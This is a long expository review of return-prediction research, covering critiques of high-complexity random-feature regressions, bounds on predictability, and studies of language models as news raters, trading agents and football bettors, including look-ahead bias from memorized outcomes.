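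In *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, Nagel (2025) describes and criticises the experiment behind this claim. Malamud and colleagues took 14 predictors from Goyal and Welch's data, added the previous month's market return as a fifteenth, and generated up to 12,000 random features from them. Each pair of features is the sine and cosine of twice a randomly weighted sum of the 15 predictors. A regression on these features, trained on only the previous 12 months, then forecasts the next month's return.

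Infinitely many sets of 12,000 coefficients reproduce 12 returns exactly, and the regression picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. When the model has about as many coefficients as observations, its forecasts are very poor, as one would expect if a perfect fit to the training data includes the noise. With many more features, however, the regression can fit the same returns with a small coefficient on each feature, and its forecasts for new months shrink toward zero.

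Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, give a formula for the estimation error in the simplest case, where the features are uncorrelated and have no predictive power. With $\gamma > 1$ features per observation, the error is $\sigma^2/(\gamma-1)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The error is ten times the noise variance at $\gamma = 1.1$, equal to it at $\gamma = 2$ and about a thousandth of it at $\gamma = 1{,}000$, the ratio in the experiment.

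A strategy that held shares in proportion to the forecast did best with the shortest windows and thousands of features. After subtracting what its exposure to the market would have earned, its return was 2.8 standard errors above zero. It also tended to cut its holdings before recessions, and Malamud and colleagues interpreted this as something the model had learned. If a model can learn to time the market from one year of data, the 67-year calculation does not apply to it.

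### What the model had learned

Nagel argues that the strategy worked without learning anything of the kind. When a regression has more coefficients than observations, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the training window, and a month gets more weight the more its predictors resemble today's. With thousands of random features, the similarity between two months is approximately

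$$e^{-2d^2},$$

where $d$ is the distance between their two sets of 15 predictor values. Two months at a distance of 0.5 have a similarity of 0.61. At a distance of 1 it is 0.14, and at 1.5 it is 0.01.

The regression forecasts by averaging the returns that followed earlier months, giving more weight to months that resembled the present one. This would be sensible with many decades of data. In a 12-month window, however, the most similar months are nearly always the most recent, because most of the predictors change slowly. The forecast is therefore high when recent returns were high, which makes the strategy a form of momentum. When the predictors are volatile, even last month looks unlike this one, so all the weights shrink and the strategy holds fewer shares. This would explain why it cut its holdings before recessions.

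To check this, Nagel wrote down a simple imitation:

$$\hat r_{t+1} = \frac{0.05}{\hat\sigma_x^2}\sum_{k=0}^{11}\frac{12-k}{78}\,r_{t-k}.$$

The imitation strategy averages the last 12 returns, with weights that decline from 12/78 for the latest month to 1/78 for the oldest, and divides the result by the recent variance of the predictors, $\hat\sigma_x^2$. It earned more for its risk than the regression with 12,000 features did. Controlling for the imitation removed about two thirds of the regression's abnormal return, and the rest was less than one standard error from zero. Both strategies made almost all their gains before the 1970s.

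Nagel then added an artificial component to the market's returns so that rises tended to precede falls. A model that learned from returns should have stopped betting on momentum, especially since last month's return was one of its predictors. The regression kept the same positive weights on recent returns and lost money.

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the recent criticisms have "little bearing" on the original theory or findings. According to Seoul National University's Korean-language seminar slides, *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), they answer Nagel by saying that changing only the returns breaks their link with the predictors, so the model is bound to fail. They also regard Nagel's formula as a distillation of the complex model, a simple copy of what it does.

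Noise would explain why a model stopped making money, but this one kept betting in the wrong direction. Its unchanged weights are better evidence of this than its loss, which was only 1.8 standard errors from zero. The complex model's formula is weak evidence of structure in returns, because it comes from slow-moving predictors and a short window rather than from patterns the model discovered in the returns. The method would produce much the same formula in a market where it lost money.

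Kelly and Malamud also ran a placebo test. They replaced the predictors with artificial series that were just as persistent but unrelated to returns, and the forecasting power disappeared. Nagel objects that their artificial series had constant volatility, which removed the timing half of the strategy. Nagel instead kept the size of every monthly surprise in each predictor and flipped its sign at random. This destroys any information in the direction of the surprises, such as whether interest rates unexpectedly rose or fell. The annual ratio of abnormal return to its volatility fell only from 0.26 to 0.23. Nagel's test cannot rule out a real signal in the sizes of the surprises, but a trader could use such a signal without 12,000 features.

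Other critics had questioned how the original paper calculated its results. Daniel Buncic found that the advantage of complexity disappears if one averages the forecasts from different random draws and then scores the average. Kelly and Malamud answer that an average of many small models is itself a complex model. Álvaro Cartea and co-authors showed that errors in measuring the predictors reduce the benefit of complexity. According to the Seoul slides, Kelly and Malamud reply that enough added noise will break any model.

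Nagel also calculates how much an investor could learn from a year of data if returns really did depend on thousands of features. In the simulated market, an investor who knew the true rule would have a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38. One who had to learn 12,000 coefficients from 12 months would have 0.005, or 0.017 a year, because twelve observations provide information about only 12 of the 12,000 directions in which the coefficients could vary. Even without noise, the yearly figure would be only about 0.1, while the actual strategy achieved about 0.3. The calculation treats the features as independent, whereas 12,000 transformations of 15 predictors overlap heavily, so there may be less to learn than it assumes, but a rule with few independent parts wouldn't need thousands of coefficients.

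### The average of the last year

Guo and colleagues give an even simpler explanation than Nagel's. The original regression had no intercept, a constant term that lets a forecast settle at the average return. According to the Seoul slides, Kelly and Malamud defend this choice by arguing that a model with an intercept would pick up the momentum effect. Guo and colleagues restored the intercept and penalised only the other coefficients. As the penalty grows, the forecast approaches the average return over the previous 12 months, the training window. They prove that if the predictors carry no information, the best possible penalty is infinite.

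The data came close to that case. In tests from 1931 to 2020, the regression with 12,000 features and no penalty had an $R^2$ of about −1 per cent relative to the 12-month average. When the researchers used each month's training data to set the penalty, this method selected the largest one available in about 48 per cent of months. The strategy had no significant abnormal return once they controlled for a strategy based on the 12-month average.

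That average had been a useful guide before 1975. In the later data, none of the forecasts had a significant abnormal return, and all of them earned less for their risk than holding the market. Guo and colleagues also replaced the predictors with blocks of data from randomly chosen periods. The real predictors had a Sharpe ratio at the 33rd percentile of the results, so the random blocks did better about two-thirds of the time.

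This undermines the claim that the model found structure in the predictors, but it doesn't show that they contain none, because an infinite penalty is also close to the best choice if the signal is real but too weak to learn from a year of data.

Nagel accepts that complex models may do better than simple ones when they have enough data, and finds the evidence more convincing when models choose among many shares and train on 30-year windows. There too, the advantage may come from having many candidates to choose from. Afsharhajari and Li (2026), in *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity*, built portfolios from up to 432 million candidate factors, using 180 months of training data. One method used all the candidates, and the other used at most 180. The first did better when there were fewer candidates, but with all 432 million the selective method had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 3.59, against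 3.53 for the first. The difference is small, but it suggests that searching a huge number of candidates can produce a fairly simple rule.

### How much noise a forecast copies

Nagel's description of a forecast as a weighted average of past returns makes it easy to calculate what a model loses when there is nothing to learn. Suppose that returns are independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and that the forecast gives past return $s$ the weight $w_s$. The forecast then has variance $\sigma^2\sum w_s^2$, all of it copied noise, and the expected squared error is

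$$\sigma^2\Big(1 + \sum_s w_s^2\Big).$$

Measured against a forecast of zero, the expected $R^2$ is minus the sum of squared weights.

| Forecast | Sum of squared weights | Expected $R^2$ on pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the last 12 months | 0.083 | −8.3% |
| Return that followed the most similar past month | 1 | −100% |
| Smallest-coefficient regression, 2 uncorrelated features per observation | 1 | −100% |
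| The same, 1,000 features per observation | 0.001 | −0.1% |

*Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series* (Andreoletti, 2026) proves a version of the third row for martingale prices, where the best forecast is always the present price. A model that is flexible enough to reproduce its training data, and that forecasts by repeating what followed the most similar earlier stretch, has at least twice the smallest possible squared error, however much data it has. The error of a model with a single coefficient gets arbitrarily close to the smallest possible as data accumulate.

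Andreoletti tested this on the euro-dollar exchange rate, recorded every 30 seconds from the end of 2020 to July 2025. A transformer learned from 811 afternoons to forecast the next 30 prices from the previous 451. On later afternoons, its average squared error was 1.71 times that of the one-coefficient model, and it did worse on about 92 per cent of those afternoons. If there was nothing to forecast, the transformer's errors were as large as those of a forecast whose squared weights sum to 0.71.

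But the error depends on how strongly the forecasts respond to noise in the training data. Having many parameters does not by itself double it, as the last row of the table shows. The proof also assumes that prices are a martingale, so it shows how flexible models behave if returns are noise but cannot establish that they are. A transformer that forecasts no change may have no more structure to learn.

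### Can a bad score hide a signal?

The limits-to-learning gap of Chen and colleagues, $\hat{\mathcal L}$, is the sum of squared weights in a model's forecasts, averaged over the months of the test. They use it to reason backwards from a model's score to the amount of noise in the data. Whatever the true rule is, the model's expected squared error is at least $\sigma^2(1+\hat{\mathcal L})$, so the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is at most the measured error divided by $1+\hat{\mathcal L}$. The rest of the outcome's variance must be predictable in principle, which gives their lower bound on the population $R^2$:

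$$R^2_* \ge \frac{R^2_{OOS}+\hat{\mathcal L}}{1+\hat{\mathcal L}}.$$

Suppose a model has an out-of-sample $R^2$ of −5 per cent and a gap of 0.3. The bound is $(-0.05+0.3)/1.3$, so the population $R^2$ is at least 19 per cent. On pure noise, the expected score would be −30 per cent, which gives a bound of zero. The bound here is positive because the model scored 25 percentage points better than that, even though its negative score suggests that it found nothing.

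Chen and colleagues fitted regressions with up to 20,000 random features to Goyal and Welch's variables, training on 1933 to 1989 and testing on 1990 to 2024. They conclude that at least 20 per cent of the variance in market returns can be predicted a month ahead. If that were true, someone who knew the forecasting rule could say whether a month's return would be above or below average about 65 per cent of the time. Using the rule to time the market would give a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 1.7, compared with about 0.4 for simply holding shares. Their best model had an $R^2$ of about 2 per cent. In their slides of May 2026, the best $R^2$ was 3 per cent, and they say of the remaining gap that "no model has filled it".

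Kelly works at Yale and at AQR Capital Management, an investment firm, and Semyon Malamud is a consultant to AQR. An investment firm has an interest in the conclusion that better models would reveal large hidden profits, so the assumptions deserve close attention, though the affiliations have no bearing on the algebra.

Some evidence suggests that the method works. Chen and colleagues applied it to 14 variables, including interest rates and valuation ratios, and one version of the bound had a correlation of 0.80 with the best score from any of their more flexible models. But for the long-term interest rate, the bound was 27 per cent and the best score was 1 per cent. For market returns, the May slides give a bound of 20 per cent with one kind of random feature and only 6 per cent with another. Both lower bounds can be correct, but the headline result depends on the higher one. That bound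 uses features that keep growing as the predictors become more extreme, so a few unusual months may have a large influence. The December 2025 paper also reports the highest bound over all the model sizes tried. Each bound allows a 5 per cent chance of error, and the highest of many has a greater chance of being too high.

The derivation requires noise that is independent over time, always has the same distribution, and has no connection with the predictors. Changing volatility could therefore distort the bound. Suppose that returns are pure noise, with half as much variance in the training period as in the test period. With a gap of 0.3, the model copies only half as much noise as the formula implies, and scores −15 per cent instead of −30. The bound is then $(-0.15+0.3)/1.3$, or 11.5 per cent, although there is nothing to predict.

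Chen and colleagues try to prevent this by dividing each return by the volatility of the previous 36 months and limiting extreme values. They also simulated noise from a GARCH model and found that the bound held with or without this correction. This suggests that ordinary volatility clustering does not break the bound. But a GARCH series has the same long-run variance in both periods, and its simulated volatility is unrelated to the predictors. In the real data, one predictor is the recent variance of share prices. If the forecasts rely most heavily on calm months, the problem in the example could remain.

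Preparing the data may also create some predictability. Chen and colleagues subtract the average return of the previous 36 months from each month's return. If returns were independent draws around a constant average, no forecast of the unadjusted return could beat that average. But the 36-month average differs from the true average by an error whose variance is 1/36 of a month's variance, and that error is already fixed when the forecast is made. Someone who knew this error could forecast the adjusted return with an $R^2$ of 1/37, or 2.7 per cent. Ratios based on share prices probably reveal part of the error, since they reflect how far prices have recently risen. This effect is too small to produce a bound of 20 per cent, but it could account for most or all of the 2 to 3 per cent that the best models achieved.

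A high bound therefore shows that the prepared returns are not the independent, unchanging noise of the formula. A predictable average return could explain this, but so could a change in volatility. This ambiguity resembles the joint-hypothesis problem in tests of market efficiency. Since no model has come close to 20 per cent, we should suspect changes in the noise at least as much as a hidden rule.

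### Rules that change while models learn them

The bound does not restrict how the predictable part of returns changes over time, so even a true population $R^2$ of 20 per cent would not imply that there is a fixed rule for a better model to learn. The rule may change before anyone has enough data to learn it, as when traders act on a published predictor and its return shrinks.

Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, add drift as a source of error, alongside too simple a model and a limited sample. The error from drift depends on how much the present differs from the least similar period in the training data. A longer training window reduces the error from the limited sample but can increase the error from drift. They also prove that no method can eliminate the error from drift, even if its model has the right form.

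In one of their examples, returns depend on a predictor through a straight line, whose slope changes by up to $\eta$ each period, plus a wave of height $g$. Ignoring constant factors, a linear model trained on the last $k$ periods has an error of about

$$g^2 + \frac1k + k\eta.$$

With $\eta = 0.0001$, the linear model's best window is 100 periods and its error is $g^2 + 0.02$. A flexible model can represent the wave but learns more slowly, so its error is about $k^{-2/3} + k\eta$. Its best window is about 200 periods, with an error of about 0.05. The linear model is therefore better if $g^2$ is below about 0.03, even though its form is wrong. If the slope never changed, the flexible model would eventually have the lower error, because it could be fitted to an ever longer record.

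Capponi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the returns of 17 US industries from 1990 to 2016. No single combination of model and training window was best throughout. During the recessions of 1990, 2001 and 2008, a linear model trained on the last 64 months beat a random forest trained on all earlier data in more than half of the industries. A procedure that kept choosing both the model and the window from recent performance had an $R^2$ of 4.9 per cent, 14 per cent higher than that of the best fixed window. Its gains were greatest in the recessions, which lasted fewer than 40 months in all. The 4.9 per cent is measured against a forecast of zero, an easy benchmark because shares rise on average. Given the market's long-run Sharpe ratio, always forecasting the average return would score about 1.2 per cent against the same benchmark.

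Drift also limits which patterns anyone could detect in the market's own past returns. If a rule lasts 20 years, only 240 months of data bear on it, and a pattern needs an $R^2$ of about $4/240$, or 1.7 per cent, to be two standard errors from zero. A weaker rule could appear and disappear without leaving enough evidence for any model to find it, unless the forecaster also had a theory of where to look or data on many shares that followed the same rule.

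## Language models as forecasters and traders

Language models offer one way around the shortage of return data because they can also learn from text. For example, they have learned that a profit warning is bad news for shareholders, and they can apply this to companies with hardly any price record. But they are difficult to test on the past. A regression fitted to data up to 1989 can be tested on 1990, but a language model trained in 2024 has already processed years of articles about how the markets of the 2010s turned out.

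### When the model has already seen the outcome

On 28 July 2020 Kodak, the photography company, announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. Its shares rose about 318 per cent the next day. A language model that reads the headline today and rates it as good news will appear to have forecast the rise, but it may have already seen the outcome in its training data.

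Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its ticker symbol and the date 29 July 2020, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down. The model put a probability of 0.9999 on "up". Its rating of a news headline about the company could therefore come from articles written after the event. Look-ahead bias is apparent forecasting skill that comes from a model having been trained on data from the test period.

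The problem extends beyond famous cases. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual US shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, again without giving it any data. The model got the direction right 75 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between its answers and the actual moves was 0.69. For periods after its training text ended, the correlation was 0.25, and the margin of error included zero.

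Hiding company names and dates helps only partly, since a model can still recognize Kodak from a headline about a loan to a photography company for making Covid drugs. So Gao and colleagues turned the Kodak question into a test for look-ahead bias. The model may answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and the combined probability it gives to "up" and "down" measures how strongly it recalls the day. For Llama-3.3-70B, this probability was on average clearly positive in the years before its December 2023 cutoff and almost zero in the year after.

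They then checked whether the model's ratings of headlines predicted returns better on the days it recalled strongly, which should not happen if the ratings depend only on the headlines. In the training period, a rating one step higher went with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. When recall was one standard deviation stronger, that difference grew by 0.067 percentage points, or about a third. In a second test, on forecasts of company investment from earnings calls, recall added about 12 per cent.

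The model may be more accurate on the days it recalls best because newspapers probably covered those days most and their headlines may be easier to interpret, rather than because it memorized the outcomes. The extra accuracy disappeared after the training cutoff, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, since the recall measure was then close to zero for nearly every company and could hardly explain anything. Stronger evidence of memorization is that the recall question alone, which contains no news, predicted next-day returns in the training period, with an effect 3.5 standard errors from zero. It could only do so if the model had stored the outcomes.

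Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, try to remove the bias while the model is answering. They run the model twice, once with the financial data and once with a prompt designed to bring out whatever it has memorised about that share and date. They then subtract part of the second answer from the first. Let $a$ be the log-odds of "buy" over "sell" with the data, $b$ the log-odds from memory alone, and $\alpha$ the strength of the correction. The corrected log-odds are

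$$(1+\alpha)\,a - \alpha\, b.$$

If the model assigns buying a probability of 73 per cent given the data ($a = 1$) and 95 per cent from memory alone ($b = 3$), a correction of strength 0.5 lowers the probability to 50 per cent. The strength depends on the share and the date, and is positive only when the model is more confident about the share on that date than it usually is. This keeps the model's general opinions, such as that Nvidia is a strong company, in the answer.

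In tests of five models on five very large companies, the method's largest average correction to a model's return for 2010 to 2020 was −67.1 per cent. In 2025, which was not in the models' training data, the method changed the average Sharpe ratio of the three larger models by no more than 0.10. It therefore mainly affects periods that the models could have memorised. But a lower return does not show that the method has removed all the memorised information, and it can also lower backtested returns by mistakenly removing real skill.

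In a live trial, a model can't have seen the outcomes in training because they haven't happened yet. But these trials tend to be too short to measure performance precisely. A yearly Sharpe ratio estimated from $T$ years of returns has a standard error of roughly $1/\sqrt T$, so a strategy with a true ratio of 1 needs about four years to be two standard errors from zero. LiveTradeBench, a live contest that Wang describes, lasted 50 trading days, which gives a standard error of about 2.2. Live contests also can't include models released after they end.

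### Models trained only on old text

Another remedy is to train a new model for each year, using only text from before that year. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) built twelve such models, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of web pages collected by its cutoff. The examples that taught the models to follow instructions could also have introduced later knowledge, because a modern model would normally write them. Yan and colleagues therefore allowed each example to use only words from a document of the right year, plus a fixed list of connecting words.

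The team gave the models 61,290 headlines about companies from 2014 to 2024 and asked whether each was good, bad or neutral for the share price. Each model rated headlines from the year after its cutoff, so the model with a 2013 cutoff rated those from 2014. Buying the shares with good headlines and selling short those with bad ones earned an average of 0.73 per cent over the following day, with an annualised Sharpe ratio of 3.20. The models' training data could not have included the outcomes, so the result suggests that language models can extract information about future returns from news.

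Yan and colleagues deducted no trading costs, although the strategy replaces its whole portfolio every day. A trader would have to pay the bid-ask spread on both the shares bought and those sold short. At 9.9 basis points, the widest typical spread in Brini's data on large US shares, the strategy would lose about 20 of its 73 basis points of daily return and keep a Sharpe ratio of about 2.3. It would break even at a spread of about 36 basis points. Trading costs would not remove the gain in large shares, but they might in small ones, especially just after news. The strategy also couldn't absorb much money, because the 61,290 headlines over eleven years average only about 22 a day.

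The time each headline was published may matter more than trading costs. Wang tested a rule on 2026 data, buying for one day after a headline reported good results or a better outlook and selling short after the opposite. When Wang matched headlines to prices by date and traded from one day's close to the next, the rule earned 32.0 basis points a trade. When Wang used the minute of publication and traded from the next opening price, it lost 6.7 basis points a trade. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the market closed, which the first test traded at a closing price set before they appeared. Yan and colleagues pair each headline with the next day's return. If they measure that return from the previous close, then for evening headlines it would include an overnight jump that no trader could have caught.

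The dated models also allow a direct estimate of look-ahead bias. When the 2024 model rated the headlines of all years, a one-standard-deviation difference in its rating went with a difference in return of 33.0 basis points, against 28.3 for the dated models, so the bias may have inflated the result by about a sixth. Yan and colleagues instead emphasise the 26.4 basis points of extra return that go with one standard deviation of disagreement between the 2024 model and the dated one. But this number would be positive even without any bias, because two models that each make occasional mistakes judge headlines better together than one does alone. The second model therefore adds information even if it was not trained on later data. Comparing two dated models would show how much of the 26.4 is due to this effect.

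Results also varied between families of dated models. PIT-4B, a larger series by Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and co-authors, had a Sharpe ratio of 3.37, while the basic version of a third family, ChronoGPT, had a ratio of 0.18. A live trial of about five months would be enough to confirm a ratio of 3.20, if it is real.

### Agents that manage a portfolio

A trading agent has to decide what to buy, how much and when to sell, which is harder than rating one headline. Wang tested six models from four companies on three periods in the US market: a rise in 2026, a slow fall in 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. After every fifth trading day, the agent received prices, indicators and recent headlines for 56 large companies. It could hold up to ten shares and could not sell short. It traded at the next morning's price, with realistic trading costs deducted.

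To limit look-ahead bias, Wang ran each period both with real names and "blind". The blind runs used codes instead of names and dates, and rescaled prices. Here are their average returns, in per cent.

| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1 | 0.4 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8 | −3.7 | 0.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | −5.3 | 16.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3 | −8.4 | 13.7 |
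| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | −1.6 | 10.6 |
| S&P 500 fund | 12.1 | −18.6 | 17.2 |
| All 56 shares equally | 11.4 | −12.4 | 40.1 |
| Trend-following rule | 19.0 | −5.9 | 67.4 |

Every model lost less than the index in 2022, but this does not necessarily show skill, because the agents kept about half of their money in cash, and a portfolio that is half in cash loses about half as much when the market falls. They also earned less than the index when the market rose in 2026. In 2020 they had 69 per cent of their money in shares at the February peak, 14 per cent at the March low and only 42 per cent at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

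Wang separated these effects by measuring how far each portfolio moved with the market as a whole, small companies, growth shares and recent winners. Alpha is the return that these exposures don't explain. None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, but this alone is weak evidence. A year of daily returns leaves an error of about 7 percentage points, so a single run could only have revealed an alpha of 14 per cent or more. The average alpha over all runs, which is stronger evidence, was −2.3 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from −4.7 to 0.1. The average alpha of the agents as a group is therefore unlikely to have been more than marginally positive.

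In a second check, Wang took the 9,101 individual purchases and sales and replaced each share with a random one from the same industry on the same day, repeating this 1,000 times. The average run ranked at the 54th percentile of its random versions, while a run with no skill should rank at the 50th. The shares that agents sold beat the index by 0.32 per cent over the next five days. According to Wang, KTD-Fin, a benchmark of trading agents on Chinese shares that also hides identities, similarly found that most of the agents' returns came from exposure to the market and to investment styles.

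The headlines made no measurable difference either. All five models that traded regularly tended to buy the companies with the best news, but the correlation between good news and returns over the next five days was 0.004. Wang then reran two of the models, first without headlines and then with each company's headlines attached to another company. Their returns changed by −0.3 and −2.2 percentage points on average, both within the margin of error.

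This doesn't contradict the result with dated models, since Yan and colleagues looked at the day after the news and Wang's agents traded once a week. In the 2026 data, Wang detected no further price movement an hour after a headline came out. If news affects prices only briefly, an agent that trades once a week will miss the effect.

The ranking of models in the table means little. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the gap between the best and worst models of 2026 was 8.7 points. In blind runs, the seed also changes the codes for the shares. Wang's test also left out the largest commercial models.

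### Two fleets in live markets

Trading agents already manage other people's money. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two systems that their company runs. In the first, users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts, and an agent in each account traded twelve memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies that mostly have no use beyond speculation. After 21 days the median account was worth 49 per cent of its starting value, and 16.2 per cent of accounts had made a profit.

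These losses are weak evidence of how well the agents forecast, because each trade cost 2.3 per cent in fees. An account that traded its whole balance 30 times would have lost half of it to fees alone. The agents ran on similar models and also tended to place similar orders in live trading. Within one hour, 1,544 of them bought the same coin.

The second system gives a better test. From June to August 2026, several hundred agents traded contracts that follow the prices of cryptocurrencies and other assets on the exchange Hyperliquid. Most used simulated money at live prices. Barton and colleagues compared them with human customers of the exchange over the last days of the record:

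| | Agents | Human traders |
|---|---|---|
| Trades that made a profit | 41% | 50% |
| Accounts in profit over the week | 15% | 53% |
| Purchases as a share of opening trades | 78% | 60% |
| Median time held | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |

The human sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may favour successful traders, and the share of profitable trades covers only four days. The fleet's loss of 217,000 dollars over seven weeks is firmer evidence. Fees explain only about a third of that loss, since the fleet would have lost 148,000 dollars without them. The simulation also left out some real costs, such as the effect of an order on the price.

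Barton and colleagues fault how the agents closed their positions. Within 24 hours, 43.2 per cent of positions had been at least 3 per cent in profit at some moment, yet about half of those ended in a loss. Luck would bring nearly as many positions to that level of profit. A price that follows a random walk touches a level within a day about twice as often as it ends the day above it. Applying this rule to the volatilities that Barton and colleagues report gives about 42 per cent, so the agents' trades did about as well as random ones.

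The agents managed risk worse than the randomness of prices forced them to. They did not adjust their borrowing for volatility, the feature of prices that past data forecast best. The median agent borrowed enough to hold five times its stake in both the calmest sixth of trades and the most volatile sixth, although prices moved almost six times as much in the latter. The share of positions forcibly closed because losses had used up the stake rose from 0.7 per cent in the calmest sixth to 4.3 per cent in the most volatile.

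How much the agents borrowed depended mainly on a risk setting chosen by the user. Asking them to calculate how far a price could fall before a forced closure didn't help, since those that did the calculation took positions of the same size. Instructions were more useful with Wang's agents. Adding a rule to keep 30 per cent in cash when the market looked uncertain cut the share of money that GPT-5.6 Luna held in stocks by 30 percentage points.

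### Betting against bookmakers

Forecasts can also be scored without any trading. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) lists several such tests, including ForecastBench, which asks models about events that haven't happened yet, and Prophet Arena, which also estimates what the forecasts would be worth in money. Look-ahead bias can't arise in these tests, but the questions cover varied one-off events, so a model gets little chance to learn from its errors. Grady and colleagues chose football because a season contains hundreds of similar matches and bookmakers' odds give a strong forecast to beat.

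KellyBench replays the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The agent starts with 100,000 pounds and must place at least one bet on each of 120 matchdays. It receives match records going back to 1993, player statistics and past odds, and it can write programs and train its own forecasting models. After each matchday it gets the new results.

The odds contain a margin of about 5.3 per cent, so a winning bet on an even chance pays 1.90 times the stake instead of 2. To profit, a bettor has to find outcomes that the bookmaker prices at 50 per cent but that have a true probability of at least 52.7 per cent. A bettor with no skill loses on average about 5 per cent of the money staked.

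Each of five models bet on the season five times, and all five lost money on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost an average of 7.9 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 lost 11.2 per cent, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 lost 89.6 per cent. Only 3 of the 25 attempts made a profit. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 33.7 per cent in one of them but lost 66 per cent on average, so judging it by that attempt alone would have overstated its skill.

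The ranking at the top is just as uncertain. AI Directory reported that in an earlier version with three attempts per model, Opus 4.6 came first with a loss of 11 per cent and GPT-5.4 lost 13.6 per cent. Adding two attempts reversed their order. All the attempts used the same season, so they cannot show how a model would do in another season.

The models lost money mainly because they forecast poorly. On the bets they placed, their log loss was worse than the bookmakers' by 0.016 for the best two models and 0.080 for Kimi. By Kelly's growth formula, someone who staked a whole bankroll according to forecasts 0.016 worse than the bookmakers' would lose about 1.6 per cent per bet even at fair odds, or 84 per cent over the 115 bets that GPT-5.4 placed on average. GPT-5.4 lost much less because it kept its stakes small, and in one attempt it cut them to pennies after concluding that it had no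 advantage.

Mistakes in carrying out the plan made the results worse. Kimi wrote a correct program for sizing its bets but never managed to run it, then accidentally staked 98 per cent of its remaining money on one match. In 8 of the 25 attempts, the agent declared the season over before it had ended. Most attempts also had no general method for newly promoted teams such as Luton Town, which had last played in the top division in 1992, before the records began.

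An agent that bet one penny on each matchday would have kept nearly all its money and finished ahead of every model's average. The rules allowed this, and it is the right strategy for anyone whose forecasts are less accurate than the odds.

### Why the agents lost

Weak results can have three causes. The available information may contain no signal strong enough to cover costs. A signal may exist in information the agent never received. Or the agent may have had the information it needed but used it badly. The studies differ in which of these causes they can detect.

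| Study | No usable signal | Missing information | Poor execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated models rating headlines | Can detect a signal before costs | Cannot tell | Not tested |
| Wang's portfolios | Tests each kind of information separately | Cannot tell | Can detect |
| Barton's fleets | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Can detect |
| KellyBench | Compares forecasts with the odds only | Cannot tell | Can detect |

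An agent's failure to profit is poor evidence that there was no signal, as Wang's own results show. GPT-5.6 Luna could recall the share movements of 2022 with a rank correlation of 0.69, and in half of the design it traded that year with real names and dates. An investor who acted on recall that accurate would have earned far more than the 14 per cent alpha detectable in a single run. Yet no run had a significant alpha, so the model's trades did not reflect the very large signal it had from look-ahead bias.

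Measuring the information directly gives better evidence for a missing signal. Wang found that nothing in the agents' prompts correlated significantly with returns over the following five days. The result covers large US companies and a single horizon. Because Wang tested each item separately, it can't exclude a pattern that appears only when several items are combined.

Grady and colleagues believe that KellyBench's agents had enough data but used it badly. Former betting fund staff wrote a 52-point list for judging strategies, and the best model, Opus 4.6, earned 26.5 per cent of the points. Higher scores were associated with smaller losses, and Opus 4.6 did better in three attempts where it could read the list. This is good evidence of poor execution, but it doesn't prove that the data were sufficient, because a better strategy might only reduce the losses. Access to thirty research papers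 on betting didn't help, but the papers supplied methods rather than new facts about the matches. To test whether information was missing, a researcher would have to give some agents an additional source, such as injury reports from the morning of the match, and compare their forecasts with those of agents without it.

KellyBench tested models from early 2026. Their makers have since released stronger models that might execute better, so its scores don't show what the best models can do now. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 real trading situations with several leading models and found no significant difference in the quality of their decisions, although some models were much more consistent than others. If better models keep making equally good decisions from the same information, the limit is more likely to be the information than the models' ability, at least for trades that last a few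 hours.
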